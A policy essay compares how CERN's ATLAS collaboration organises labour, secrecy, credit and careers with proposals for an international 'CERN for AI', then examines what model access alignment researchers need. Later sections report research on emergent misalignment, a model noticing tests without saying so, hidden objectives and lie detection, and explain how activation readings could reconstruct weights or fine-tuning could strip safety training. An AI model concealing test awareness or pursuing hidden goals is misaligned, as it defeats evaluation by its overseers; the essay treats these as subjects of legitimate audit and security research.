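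An experiment's management also cannot make anyone send more people, whereas a company short of labour would reassign staff. ATLAS reported in April 2026 that it had hardly any spare labour for the upgrade. It surveyed its institutes about whom they could offer, and the replies suggested there would be enough people overall but too few engineers on some projects. The management asked the funding agencies for continued support and said it would welcome extra posts and technicians from CERN.

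*Collisions and Collaboration* (Boisot, Nordberg, Yami and Nicquevert, 2011), a book on the building of ATLAS, describes managers who had to persuade the members because they could not give them orders. Persuasion worked well enough to build one of the most complicated instruments in the world. But the members of ATLAS all wanted a working detector, and none of them could have built one alone. An AI company that lent researchers to an international project might be able to build a frontier model by itself, and it would then have much less to fear from being excluded.

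### What members keep to themselves

CERN's Convention seems to forbid secrecy. Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available in some other way. Slovenia's ratification law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave* (Uradni list RS, 2025), includes the Convention's English text.

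The article covers results, though, and sets no deadline. A collaboration can therefore keep its raw data and unfinished analyses to itself, and every LHC experiment does so. Members have good reason to want this, since otherwise a rival whose university had contributed nothing could download the data on the first day and publish before a physicist who had spent ten years building the detector.

The General Conditions allow each institution to use the data and knowledge from an experiment for its own "scientific non-military purposes". This restriction binds only the members, so a weapons laboratory can still read any result published in a journal. The limit on military use works mainly because results such as a measurement of the Higgs boson are of little use to a weapons laboratory.

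An institution may bring proprietary software or designs into the experiment if it tells the others in writing about any restrictions. The other institutions get a free licence to use the software or designs for the experiment, but no further rights. The Convention also lets a member state withhold information when it believes that sharing would harm its security. Neither provision gives CERN a general power to keep its own results secret.

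Before publication, an analysis goes through several rounds of internal review. The physicists who did it write an internal note that is much more detailed than the eventual paper. Specialists in the same area examine the note, and then a small committee of members who did not do the work questions the physicists about it, often for months. A draft of the paper goes to the whole collaboration for comment. No one can show the result in public until the collaboration's leaders approve the final version.

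Secrecy between ATLAS and CMS also has a scientific use. The two collaborations measure many of the same things with different detectors, and if one knew what the other was about to announce, its physicists might unconsciously look harder for errors in a result that disagreed. For example, CMS had reported an excess of top quark pairs just above the minimum energy needed to make them, a possible sign that the two quarks briefly form a bound state called toponium. By April 2026, KEK notes, ATLAS had seen a significant excess in the same kind of event, and CMS had seen one in another kind. The ATLAS result would have been weaker evidence if the two groups had been sharing unpublished plots.

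The collaborations publish nearly all their papers open access. Under the open data policy they adopted in 2020, the LHC experiments aim to start releasing data suitable for research about five years after recording it, and to release the full dataset by the time each experiment closes. ATLAS made its first large release of research data in July 2024, with proton collisions from 2015 and 2016. Outsiders can therefore check old results, while members keep first use of new data for about as long as a doctorate and a short postdoctoral job take.

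### The leak of April 2011

A five-year reserve period depends on several thousand people keeping quiet. On 21 April 2011, someone, apparently one of them, anonymously posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note in the comments of *Not Even Wrong*, a blog by the mathematician Peter Woit.

In the note, a small group of ATLAS members reported an excess of photon pairs that matched a new particle with a mass of about 115 gigaelectronvolts, close to where an earlier CERN accelerator had seen a faint hint of the Higgs boson. They gave the excess a significance of four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a fluctuation that large about once in 30,000 tries at any one mass, but they had looked at many masses, which made a chance excess more likely. The excess was also about thirty times larger than the standard theory predicted for a Higgs boson, and they took it as evidence of physics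 beyond that theory.

Any member of ATLAS could file such a note, and no reviewer had approved this one, but it was in the news within days. A CERN spokesman explained that reviewers reject most such notes early on, which was true, but the coverage continued. ATLAS gave a proper answer about three weeks after the leak, when it released a search for photon pairs that included more data and showed no sign of the excess. The Higgs boson that ATLAS and CMS discovered in 2012 had a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts and was unrelated to the leaked signal.

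Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the abstract. ATLAS had about 3,000 scientific members at the time, and any of them could have copied the text.

The leak did not do much damage. It caused some embarrassment to the people who wrote the note, and ATLAS had to explain to the public how internal review works, but the next dataset refuted the false claim. In one respect the episode even supports the rules, because it showed what would happen if every preliminary bump reached the newspapers. It gives less reason to be confident that secrecy will hold. A group of this size could keep most of its drafts private most of the time, which was all that particle physics needed. Model weights would need stronger protection, because a single successful copy would be enough to defeat the secrecy and no later result could undo it.

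### Credit

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint paper with 5,154 authors on their measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The article took up nine pages, and the names and addresses took up another 24.

The ordinary papers are not much better as a guide to who did what. CERN counts 74 ATLAS physics papers for 2025, and with few exceptions each author's name would have gone on all of them. The author list had 2,544 names that autumn, so there was about one paper for every 34 authors. A hiring committee can therefore learn little from a candidate's ATLAS publication list except that the candidate belonged to ATLAS.

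People in the field know this and look at other evidence. The CIEMAT slides, which the Spanish groups drew up to plan their grant applications, devote several pages to the posts each physicist has held and include a count of 186 conference talks in five years. The collaboration chooses one speaker for each talk, and coordinating posts go to people their colleagues trust to run part of the experiment. Letters of recommendation and internal notes, which name the people who did the analysis, provide more evidence. The European Committee for Future Accelerators thought the problem serious enough to survey particle physicists about it in 2018.

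The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years among physicists at CERN and found that their long author lists reflected how they thought about their work. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared the physicists with molecular biologists, whose laboratories centered on individual researchers and their claims. She argued that in the physics experiments, knowledge had come to belong largely to the collaboration instead of the individual. Members still judged one another constantly, but in meetings and conversation.

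Her account helps explain why many physicists defend the alphabetical list. An analysis depends on the people who built the detector and kept it cold and calibrated, and a list of only the five people who made the final plot would leave them out. Ranking names by merit would also give thousands of people a reason to quarrel over every paper. The defence is convincing on fairness within the collaboration, but it is weaker for someone applying for a job elsewhere, where nobody heard the conversations.

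Smaller experiments can be more selective about authorship. In NA61/SHINE, each institution's representative decides which of its members should sign a given paper, and technical papers need to name only the people who worked on the project. An AI project would have fewer authors than ATLAS for a long time and could copy these rules. Alignment researchers who want to stay employable in universities and companies would have good reason to ask for them.

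### Early careers

Collaborations do not employ their members, so they can't offer them careers. A student who has spent four years on a detector for CMS has to find the next job at a university or laboratory that has money to hire.

CIEMAT lists what became of the 22 people who completed doctorates in the CMS group at the Institute of Physics of Cantabria between 2010 and 2025. Eleven were still in research, one worked on the institute's support staff, and the other ten had left particle physics for companies, teaching or other work. Of the nine who finished in 2020 or later, five were on temporary research posts and none seems to have had a permanent one. This is one group in one country, but the pattern would surprise few people in the field.

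Not everyone who leaves has failed to get a job. The slides present the alumni who work in industry as part of Spain's return on its money, and several of them lead data or software teams. Particle physics has always trained many more people than it can keep. But with each departure, an experiment loses someone who knew how a particular piece of equipment behaved, and the group has to train a replacement.

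Funding decisions in researchers' home countries can also remove posts that an experiment relies on. In Britain, the spending plans that the national research funder, UKRI, describes in *Introduction and context* include a 20 per cent cut in support for a government laboratory's particle physics department. The Particle Action Group (2026), which campaigns against the cuts, estimates that Britain is losing 220 to 260 publicly funded full-time posts a year across particle physics, astronomy and related fields. UK institutions supply 11.6 per cent of ATLAS authors, the second-largest share, after the United States.

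Britain was more reassuring at the Resources Review Board in April 2026. It promised that the budget for the next few years would hold up to some extent, and said that many of the reductions were efficiency savings and that it remained committed in the long term. It also admitted that money was tight and said that an independent panel would review the matter in 2027. The campaigners and the government may be counting different things, since the campaigners' estimate includes theorists, accelerator physicists and astronomers who have no part in ATLAS. Either way, the collaboration had no say in the reductions.

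ATLAS and the other three large experiments have made a small contribution of their own. Their Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics has led to grants, up to four a year from 2026, for doctoral students who work on the upgrades at CERN. ATLAS alone has more than a thousand doctoral students.

### Slow decisions

In October 2025 the ATLAS management asked the funding agencies to approve a "strategic fund" of up to 2.4 million francs, a tenth of the common fund for the detector upgrade. Management could spend this money on unexpected problems without waiting for the next meeting. Tests had already revealed one such problem, a weakness in a power converter that CERN had developed and that several of the new detectors were going to use.

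The agencies said no for the time being. They would have had to make up any shortfall in the common fund later, and they wanted to discuss it first. They still had not agreed when they met again in April 2026, and the management promised to prepare a different proposal, based on new money, for the board meeting due on 26 and 27 October, a year after the first request. One part of the upgrade already had only two months of spare time in its schedule when the discussion began.

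This delay came at least partly from reasonable caution. The representatives spend public money from some forty countries, and a manager who can commit it without asking them has in effect changed the terms of the memorandum. Their caution didn't affect the ordinary budget, which they approved at the same meeting.

Publication is slow for a different reason: every result has to satisfy so many people. In 2023, CMS set up a task force to shorten the time its papers take. By October 2025, ATLAS had published 1,417 papers, but only 26 used data from the LHC run that began in 2022. Review accounts for only part of that lag, because physicists often prefer to wait for a complete dataset. Careful review also has advantages, as the leaked Higgs note showed. A delay of two or three years does little harm in particle physics, because protons don't change. But frontier models change within months,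 and researchers who found a dangerous flaw in one would need to report it to the people running the model long before a collaboration of three thousand had finished commenting on the draft.

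## How proposals for an international AI project would staff it

Most plans for a "CERN for AI" focus much more on CERN's shared machine than on the people who use it. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, has one of the more detailed plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he summarises CERN as a group of countries that "built and jointly manage expensive scientific instruments", which is true but omits the hundreds of institutions that employ the physicists.

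The name "CERN for AI" also covers several different projects. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it, according to a reply to a reader under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The reply lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, an effort to give Europe enough computing power to compete, and a joint project to build frontier models. Its author wrote it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it is only a rough guide. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction between a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most capable models, and a "CERN for AI for Good", which would work on problems such as clean energy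 and medical research.

An "AI for Good" project could probably let researchers join while keeping their employers, as CERN does, because it would have little worth stealing. The other kinds of project need access to a frontier model, and the proposals for them differ on how many outsiders would get that access.

### A safety institute that borrows its models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed something close to a CERN for alignment researchers, an AI Safety Project that would recruit leading experts and get access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. Several of its authors, including Brundage, worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

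An international project could hire experts or borrow them from their current employers. An alignment researcher who leaves a frontier company to join the project loses access to the model they were studying. A researcher who stays on the company's payroll keeps that access, but a rival company may not want a competitor's employee to examine its model.

CERN does not have this problem because it owns its accelerator, whereas the AI Safety Project would depend on other people's machines. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly thought that a CERN-like body for frontier safety would need privileged, structured access to companies' models. Each company could then set its own conditions, including who employs the visiting researchers, so a researcher would need consent from the company as well as from their home institution.

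### A European laboratory with two kinds of team

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a CERN for AI. That September the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), published a design for one. *CERN for AI* called for €30–35 billion over three years and for leaders who could attract top talent quickly.

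CFG's second report goes into much more detail about who would do the research. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) write that the project's research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of Europe's existing universities, companies or public research bodies. They argue that universities reward publications and divide researchers into departments, that European companies avoid risk, and that public research has too much bureaucracy. They praise CERN, partly because its scientists take new techniques back to their home institutions.

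Their main model is ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. At agencies of this type, a programme director picks an ambitious problem and pays teams elsewhere to work on it for five to seven years, rather than hiring researchers full-time. In CFG's version, a new director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it before independent experts, and could then award grants and choose partners with little interference.

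Researchers in the partner teams would presumably keep their employers, as CERN's users do. But an ARPA-style programme would pay their universities, whereas universities pay to take part in ATLAS. The director could therefore end the grant of a team that failed to deliver, a power that the spokesperson of a physics collaboration lacks.

Petropoulos and colleagues do not think this arrangement suits sensitive work, so they would add a second track of full-time, in-house teams, often in secure buildings at a central site. These teams would handle research with dangerous uses and jobs such as scaling up a large general-purpose model. The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a lower or an upper security tier at the end of its three-month trial. Programmes in the upper tier would almost always use in-house teams and collaborate very little with outsiders.

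Alignment researchers could end up on either track. The report reserves at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for fundamental research, which includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A university group could do this work on a model the laboratory was willing to share. Work on the laboratory's most capable model would probably fall in the upper tier, where researchers would be less free to take the techniques they developed back to their home institutions, even though they would learn the most about that model.

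Other outsiders would lose access too as the models became more dangerous. The laboratory would release its early models openly. When that became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding. When the weights became too dangerous to license, it would run the models itself and let customers send queries. During the licensing stage, a company that had paid for a licence could hold weights that a university partner had never seen. An alignment researcher might then get more access to the model by working for the company.

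The terms could also change during a researcher's stay. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to decide beforehand which gains in capability would trigger stricter rules, such as more vetting, security clearances for many more people, or moving work to a central site. The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The United States would not be a founding member, though its universities send more users to CERN than those of any other country.

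The two tracks are in some tension. In a separate submission on European research policy, the Centre for Future Generations argued that frontier research benefits from concentrating computing power and talent, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. If that is right, the in-house teams will do the most important work, and the network of partners may matter more for political support, since it lets many countries host some of the research.

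### Countries that contribute people

Some proposals would have countries pool their researchers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI expertise but too little computing power to build frontier models alone. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The paper's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, who also worked on the 2023 proposal for an AI Safety Project.

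Their partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member states, because they think leading researchers need to work near one another. They cite Meta, which had plenty of data and computing power but seems to have struggled because it lacked such researchers. The bridge powers would use high salaries and the promise of responsible work on important questions to "call home" researchers.

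As evidence that this could succeed, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China. They drew the hundred from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" and counted anyone who worked in or came from a third country. A researcher born in Canada who had spent twenty years in California would count. The figure shows that the bridge powers have many people to ask, but not how many would come. It is even weaker evidence about alignment researchers, whose field is young and who may not have had time to collect as many citations.

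The blueprint does not say who would employ these researchers. Calling them home suggests a new job, but the blueprint also says, in a note on CERN's system of contributions, that members could contribute talent, alongside money, data or computing power, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. A country could contribute talent by lending researchers who stayed on the payroll of a university or government institute, much as institutions supply labour to a CERN experiment.

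But researchers on loan would return to their employers knowing things the partnership wanted to protect. The founding members would decide whether to license, centrally host or openly release their models, but Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents. Any agreement would have to cover secrets the members developed together. A patent still binds researchers after they return to their employers, but a claim on what they remember is much harder to enforce.

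*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) also proposes that countries contribute people, but to a project led by the United States. The US government, its allies and American companies would jointly train frontier models at heavily secured sites. Britain and Canada would contribute talent, the Netherlands and East Asian countries would contribute their parts of the chip industry, and countries such as France could provide electricity.

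Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. He puts the national project first on security because a single government can impose strict rules on personnel, buildings and computers. These rankings are his judgements, but he is probably right about security, since every ally that sends people adds another government whose vetting the others must trust.

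Belfield also describes how Britain and Canada handed over their research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but had no part in the decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. He expects the United States to consult its allies this time but still make the final decisions, so the allies' main protection would be their ability to withdraw. A threat to withdraw would be more credible if their scientists still had jobs at home, because a government can recall people it has lent more easily than people who have emigrated.

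### A single secure project

Brundage would eventually bring the leading companies and countries into one effort. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, then scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits. Security comes first because he expects thieves to take any advances that the project cannot protect. He wants security at level 5, the highest on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

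Unlike the upper tier in CFG's design, Brundage's project would open its most capable systems to people it did not employ. Within the project's defences, scientists from around the world could study these systems either on-site or through special application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a researcher query a model running on someone else's computers. Interpretability researchers now have to choose between open-weight models somewhat behind the frontier and jobs at the companies that have the best models.

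He does not say who would employ the staff, or whether the project would be a government agency, a non-profit or something else. Some of his details suggest that researchers would stay with their employers at first. For example, experts from each company would test the others' models for dangerous behaviour, and several companies might share a data centre's power supply and guards while keeping separate chips. He also doubts that the project should try to replace private companies.

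This would get harder in the third step, when the members combined their engineers and research secrets to scale up one system or a few. An engineer still on one company's payroll would learn what its competitors knew. Brundage's main answer to leaks is to divide the secrets so that no single person can give away much. He wants to try this on a small scale first because it might damage the project's culture or make outsiders distrust it. Dividing the secrets would also limit how much visiting researchers could learn, whoever employed them.

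*We can prevent AI disaster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). A worldwide moratorium would ban training AI systems above a set amount of computing power anywhere else, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a similar plan to train frontier models in one facility and share them under the supervision of an international agency.

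If the moratorium held, no other employer could train a competing frontier model, so researchers visiting from companies would have less to gain by taking secrets back. But academics need to publish, and under MAGIC's rule a university researcher might have to wait years for permission. CERN experiments also review results before publication, but they do not have to prove that the results are safe to publish.

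In *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a smaller proposal, the participating AI companies would contribute expertise and part of their workforce. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an alternative to a public project, in which one company would develop AGI and investors from around the world could buy its shares. The American government could insist on vetting the company's technical staff. That would be simpler than vetting visitors from dozens of employers, but the staff would be ordinary employees, so the arrangement would not help an alignment researcher who wanted to stay at a university.

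### What the EU has set up

The EU has used the "CERN for AI" label for something much smaller. In March 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" to help researchers in other fields use AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. A Commission source told Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, that it would most likely start as a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and might expand from 2028. Two European associations for AI and robotics research had asked for €100 billion over six years.

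A scheme called RAISE has since taken up the idea. Griffin (2026) reported in February that the Commission was offering €90–100 million for AI in science, in areas such as advanced materials, agriculture and healthcare, as a step towards a "virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". CFG had asked for at least 300 times as much. Researchers in a virtual institute would presumably stay at their own universities, so RAISE may well resemble CERN in who employs them, which is easy to arrange because RAISE has no frontier model to guard.

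The EU is spending far more on computing. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for a partnership called InvestAI, part of a planned €200 billion from public and private sources. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that Max Reddel of CFG welcomed the amount but asked where the new facilities would be and how they would be run. The EU had already begun to fund "AI factories", which give start-ups and academics access to computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that the EU's maximum investment in one factory, €400 million, would buy about 5,000 advanced chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five larger "gigafactories" to reach that size by 2027.

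A CERN for AI would need more than chips. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of applying the CERN name to initiatives that fall far short of it. The article argues that CERN's founding convention matters more than any single discovery, because it gave Europe a tested way to organise large research programmes. The criticism seems fair, since CERN's treaty created a permanent body with which a university can sign an agreement. Without such a body, it is hard to see who would fill CERN's role for a visiting AI researcher. The article also notes that European scientists hold central positions in nearly all the American companies at the frontier of AI. Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring these scientists home.

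CFG thought the science version was too small as well. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it called for an institute that could produce world-leading models and win Europe a share of a market worth trillions of euros.

### Whether the idea is a distraction

The LessWrong post objects to the bigger versions too. Its author assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will rather than research. A new European laboratory seems politically possible, but the author expects it to stay two or three generations behind the leaders unless they stop, and sees little safety benefit in another company-like developer trying to catch up. The author also argues that a safety institute without enforcement powers would not change the leaders' incentives.

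The author thinks a merger of the leading companies, combined with a pause, would help, and would support it if it were a credible option. But persuading Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to join a single project looks much harder than founding a new institution, and even Mistral, a French company well behind them, would probably resist. The post therefore calls for a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an agency to verify compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The EU followed roughly this order when it passed its AI Act, then set up an office to apply it and left many technical thresholds for later.

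This is a strong argument against presenting a European competitor mainly as a safety measure. It has less force against CFG's economic case, and a joint project need not replace enforcement. Belfield proposes both a joint project and enforcement, with an international agency to monitor frontier AI and controls on advanced chips to back it up. In the post's defense, it is quite possible that governments have limited attention and will prefer a new laboratory to a treaty that restrains them.

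The argument is weakest against a safety institute. A treaty could forbid models with certain dangerous abilities, but inspectors would still need reliable ways to detect them, and developing those is partly alignment research. According to the post itself, technical consortia are now working with the EU's AI Office to define thresholds under the AI Act. An IAEA for AI would need similar experts. Many of them work for the companies it would inspect, so it would have to decide whether they could keep those jobs.

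## What access to a model alignment research needs

Some alignment researchers need only a frontier developer's published papers, while others cannot start until they can see inside the model or learn how the developer trained it. A project that wanted to admit researchers who stay with their employers would have to work out how much access each kind of research needs, and whether that access would let someone leave with a copy of the model.

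Granting access in measured amounts is usually called structured access. *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own computers and let most people only send queries. Approved researchers could look further inside the models if they agreed not to share anything that would help others recreate them.

### From published results to the weights

| Access | What a researcher can do | Could they leave with a copy? |
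|---|---|---|
| Published results | Build theories and design tests | No |
| Open-weight models | Run, alter and retrain a model, usually one behind the frontier | Yes, legitimately, but only of the open model |
| Queries to a finished model | Test its behaviour and look for prompts that make it fail | No, but they could train an imitation on its answers |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Change its behaviour with further training and test the result | No, with the same risk of imitation |
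| Remote work on internal activations | Trace and alter the calculations behind an answer | Not directly, but detailed readings could let them reconstruct weights |
| Training data, checkpoints and reward signals | Study how a behaviour arose | Yes, of an earlier version, if they can download checkpoints |
| The weights | Run any experiment on the finished model | Yes, unless the weights stay on guarded computers |

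Open-weight models come early in the table because anyone can download them without asking. A researcher can use one to do most of what the later rows describe, but it is a different model from the one the project would be guarding.

A researcher with query access sends the model text and reads its reply. Some interfaces also show how likely the model was to produce each word. Queries don't let anyone download the model's weights, but a competitor can train a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. Bucknall and Trager (2023) pointed out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that this had become a cheap way to copy some of a model's abilities. A developer can make such copying harder by limiting the number of queries.

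Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a small set of examples. The researcher supplies the examples through the interface, and the training runs on the developer's computers, so the altered weights stay there. The researcher may still get to use a more dangerous model, because a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while answering a question. They change with every word, while the model's weights stay fixed from one question to the next. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for remote access that lets a researcher run any procedure on a model's internals but not copy its weights.

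That last condition is hard to guarantee. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of activations x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. Someone who can read both lists exactly for enough different questions can solve for W using simultaneous equations. If x has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 suitably varied readings are enough. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction. They add that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, since a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. One partial remedy is to keep the activations on the server and return only results, such as the accuracy of a lie detector that the researcher has trained on them.

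There is little agreement on how risky each arrangement is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how different forms of access affect model theft as an unanswered research question. RUSI, a British defence think tank, offers an "Access–Risk Matrix" for decisions about access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. But RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a meeting of about 40 experts, notes that the field still has no shared working definition of access.

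A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model, so the project would have to guard it almost as carefully. Reward signals are the scores that a training process gives to a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. These scores and the training data do not contain the model, but a competitor could use them to build a similar one. Researchers cannot learn this training history from the weights alone, so Casper and colleagues treat training data, source code and documentation as a separate kind of access, which they call "outside-the-box".

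### One interpretability study at each level

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows what these differences mean in practice. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it misbehave in ways unrelated to code. When they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

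*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a small set of directions in the model's activations, which are fixed patterns that can be present to varying degrees. The researchers found that four unrelated fine-tuning domains shared these directions, which were already in the model before fine-tuning began.

They then tested whether these directions cause the misbehaviour. If h is the list of activations at some point, and the columns of U are the directions, perpendicular to one another and of length one, then h − UUᵀh is the same list with the persona removed. Removing the persona throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment, and adding more of it produced more, up to 45.4 per cent. Removing the directions from the gradients, the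 corrections that training applies to the weights, made no difference.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a closed frontier model has the same weakness. The published papers supply a hypothesis and a good control experiment. A theorist could derive further predictions, for instance that any examples suggesting bad intentions should have a similar effect. The researcher could, and probably should, repeat every step on an open-weight model, where mistakes matter less, but the closed model might still behave differently.

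By querying the closed model, researchers could measure how often it gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. A low rate would be reassuring about the version on sale, but they could not produce the fault themselves, so they could not find out how easily it arises. With a fine-tuning interface, they could train one copy on the insecure code and another on the security-course version, then compare the copies' answers to unrelated questions. This would reproduce the original discovery if the developer's filters accepted the data, but it would not explain the cause.

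The researcher needs the activations to find the cause. Remote access would let them look for the shared directions and add them to the untouched model. The experiment that prevented misalignment also requires the service to alter activations during fine-tuning. An interface that offered fine-tuning and activation readings as separate functions would not support this experiment or the comparison with the gradients.

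Training data and checkpoints would let the researcher investigate where the persona came from. The researcher could measure it in a series of checkpoints, see when it appeared, and look at the data the model was training on at the time. The reward signals might show whether the developer's training accidentally strengthens the persona.

Given all that access, having the weights would add little beyond speed and convenience, which is encouraging for a project that wants to keep its weights private. However, the necessary operations are easy to list once the study is finished. The researchers who first did the study could not have known exactly which operations they would need, and an interface built around their paper might be useless for the next idea.

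### How much access each kind of research needs

The minimum differs a good deal from one kind of alignment research to another.

| Kind of work | Least access that usually suffices | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Published results | Training details, to check the theory's assumptions |
| Behavioural testing | Queries to a fixed version of the model | Fine-tuning and versions without safeguards, which can reveal hidden abilities |
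| Interpretability | Remote work on activations | Training data, to explain where a pattern came from |
| Training methods | Fine-tuning with an objective the researcher chooses | The developer's reward signals |
| How a failure arises during training | Checkpoints, training data and reward signals | The chance to repeat part of the training with changes |

The most detailed evidence on what researchers use is now three years old. Bucknall and Trager classified 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers in 2023. Of the 19 papers about making models follow users' preferences, 11 studied a model that the researchers or their organisation had built, eight studied an open one, and none used a developer's API. Interpretability was similar, with 14 papers on in-house models, nine on open ones and two on a mixture. Evaluation was the only area where many papers, five out of 15, relied on an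 API alone.

Bucknall and Trager began their search with the publications of five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited those. The sample therefore leans towards people who already had inside access. It also records the access they used, which may be more than they needed.

Seven of the researchers interviewed, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. An interpretability researcher, asked what the work required, answered that "you'd need everything". Without details of a model's training, one author assumed that its developer had used human feedback, explained the model's behaviour on that basis, and learned after publication that the assumption was wrong.

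In 2023 that answer mattered little for frontier models, because interpretability methods were too immature to use on them. Most of the work was on toy models, some with a single layer. The methods have since improved. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its answers. This would have been hard to find from the answers alone, and an outsider could not have looked for it in the activations.

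Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone were not enough for a serious audit. A query can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. A tester limited to queries can only look for flattery in conversations, while one with access to the model's activations can check whether the user's politics are detectable inside the model. If they aren't, the model has nothing to adapt to. This is stronger evidence, though a weak detector might miss information that the model can use.

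Later experiments mostly support them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a contest in which teams tried to uncover an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to an API did not. The contest does not show how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the data.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how well small neural networks could detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters each. They varied the detectors' access to the model, starting with the reply alone, then adding the word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time. The first hidden layer made a large difference, and further layers added little. For kinds of lies that were not in the training data, more access did not always help, but using a larger detector did.

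If this holds more widely, a project could give many researchers access to a small part of the activations and withhold the rest. But lie detection is only one task, and finding out why a model lies will probably require more layers than detecting that it does. Goyal and colleagues also point out that better methods might get more out of the same access.

Even behavioural testing needs more than an ordinary chat window. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed model is suitable for evaluation "only in principle", because its developer can change it at any time. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 per cent. Nobody can repeat that comparison, because the two versions of GPT-3.5 it used are no longer available. A closed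 model may also have hidden instructions and filters around it, and a tester cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. For research on a model's internal mechanisms, the paper rules out closed models and rates open weights as sufficient only "sometimes".

A project could fix several of these problems without revealing anything secret. It could keep old versions of the model running, tell researchers which version they are using, and offer a version without filters to people it trusts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats information about the model and the time allowed for testing as separate from access to the model itself. Time matters especially to researchers who stay with their employers, because a professor who teaches on Mondays and Tuesdays can do little with full access for one week.

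### What outsiders can use now

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the nearest thing to a user facility for studying the inside of language models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it. NDIF is based at Northeastern University in Boston and uses public supercomputers, according to NSF's review *NAIRR at 2 years*.

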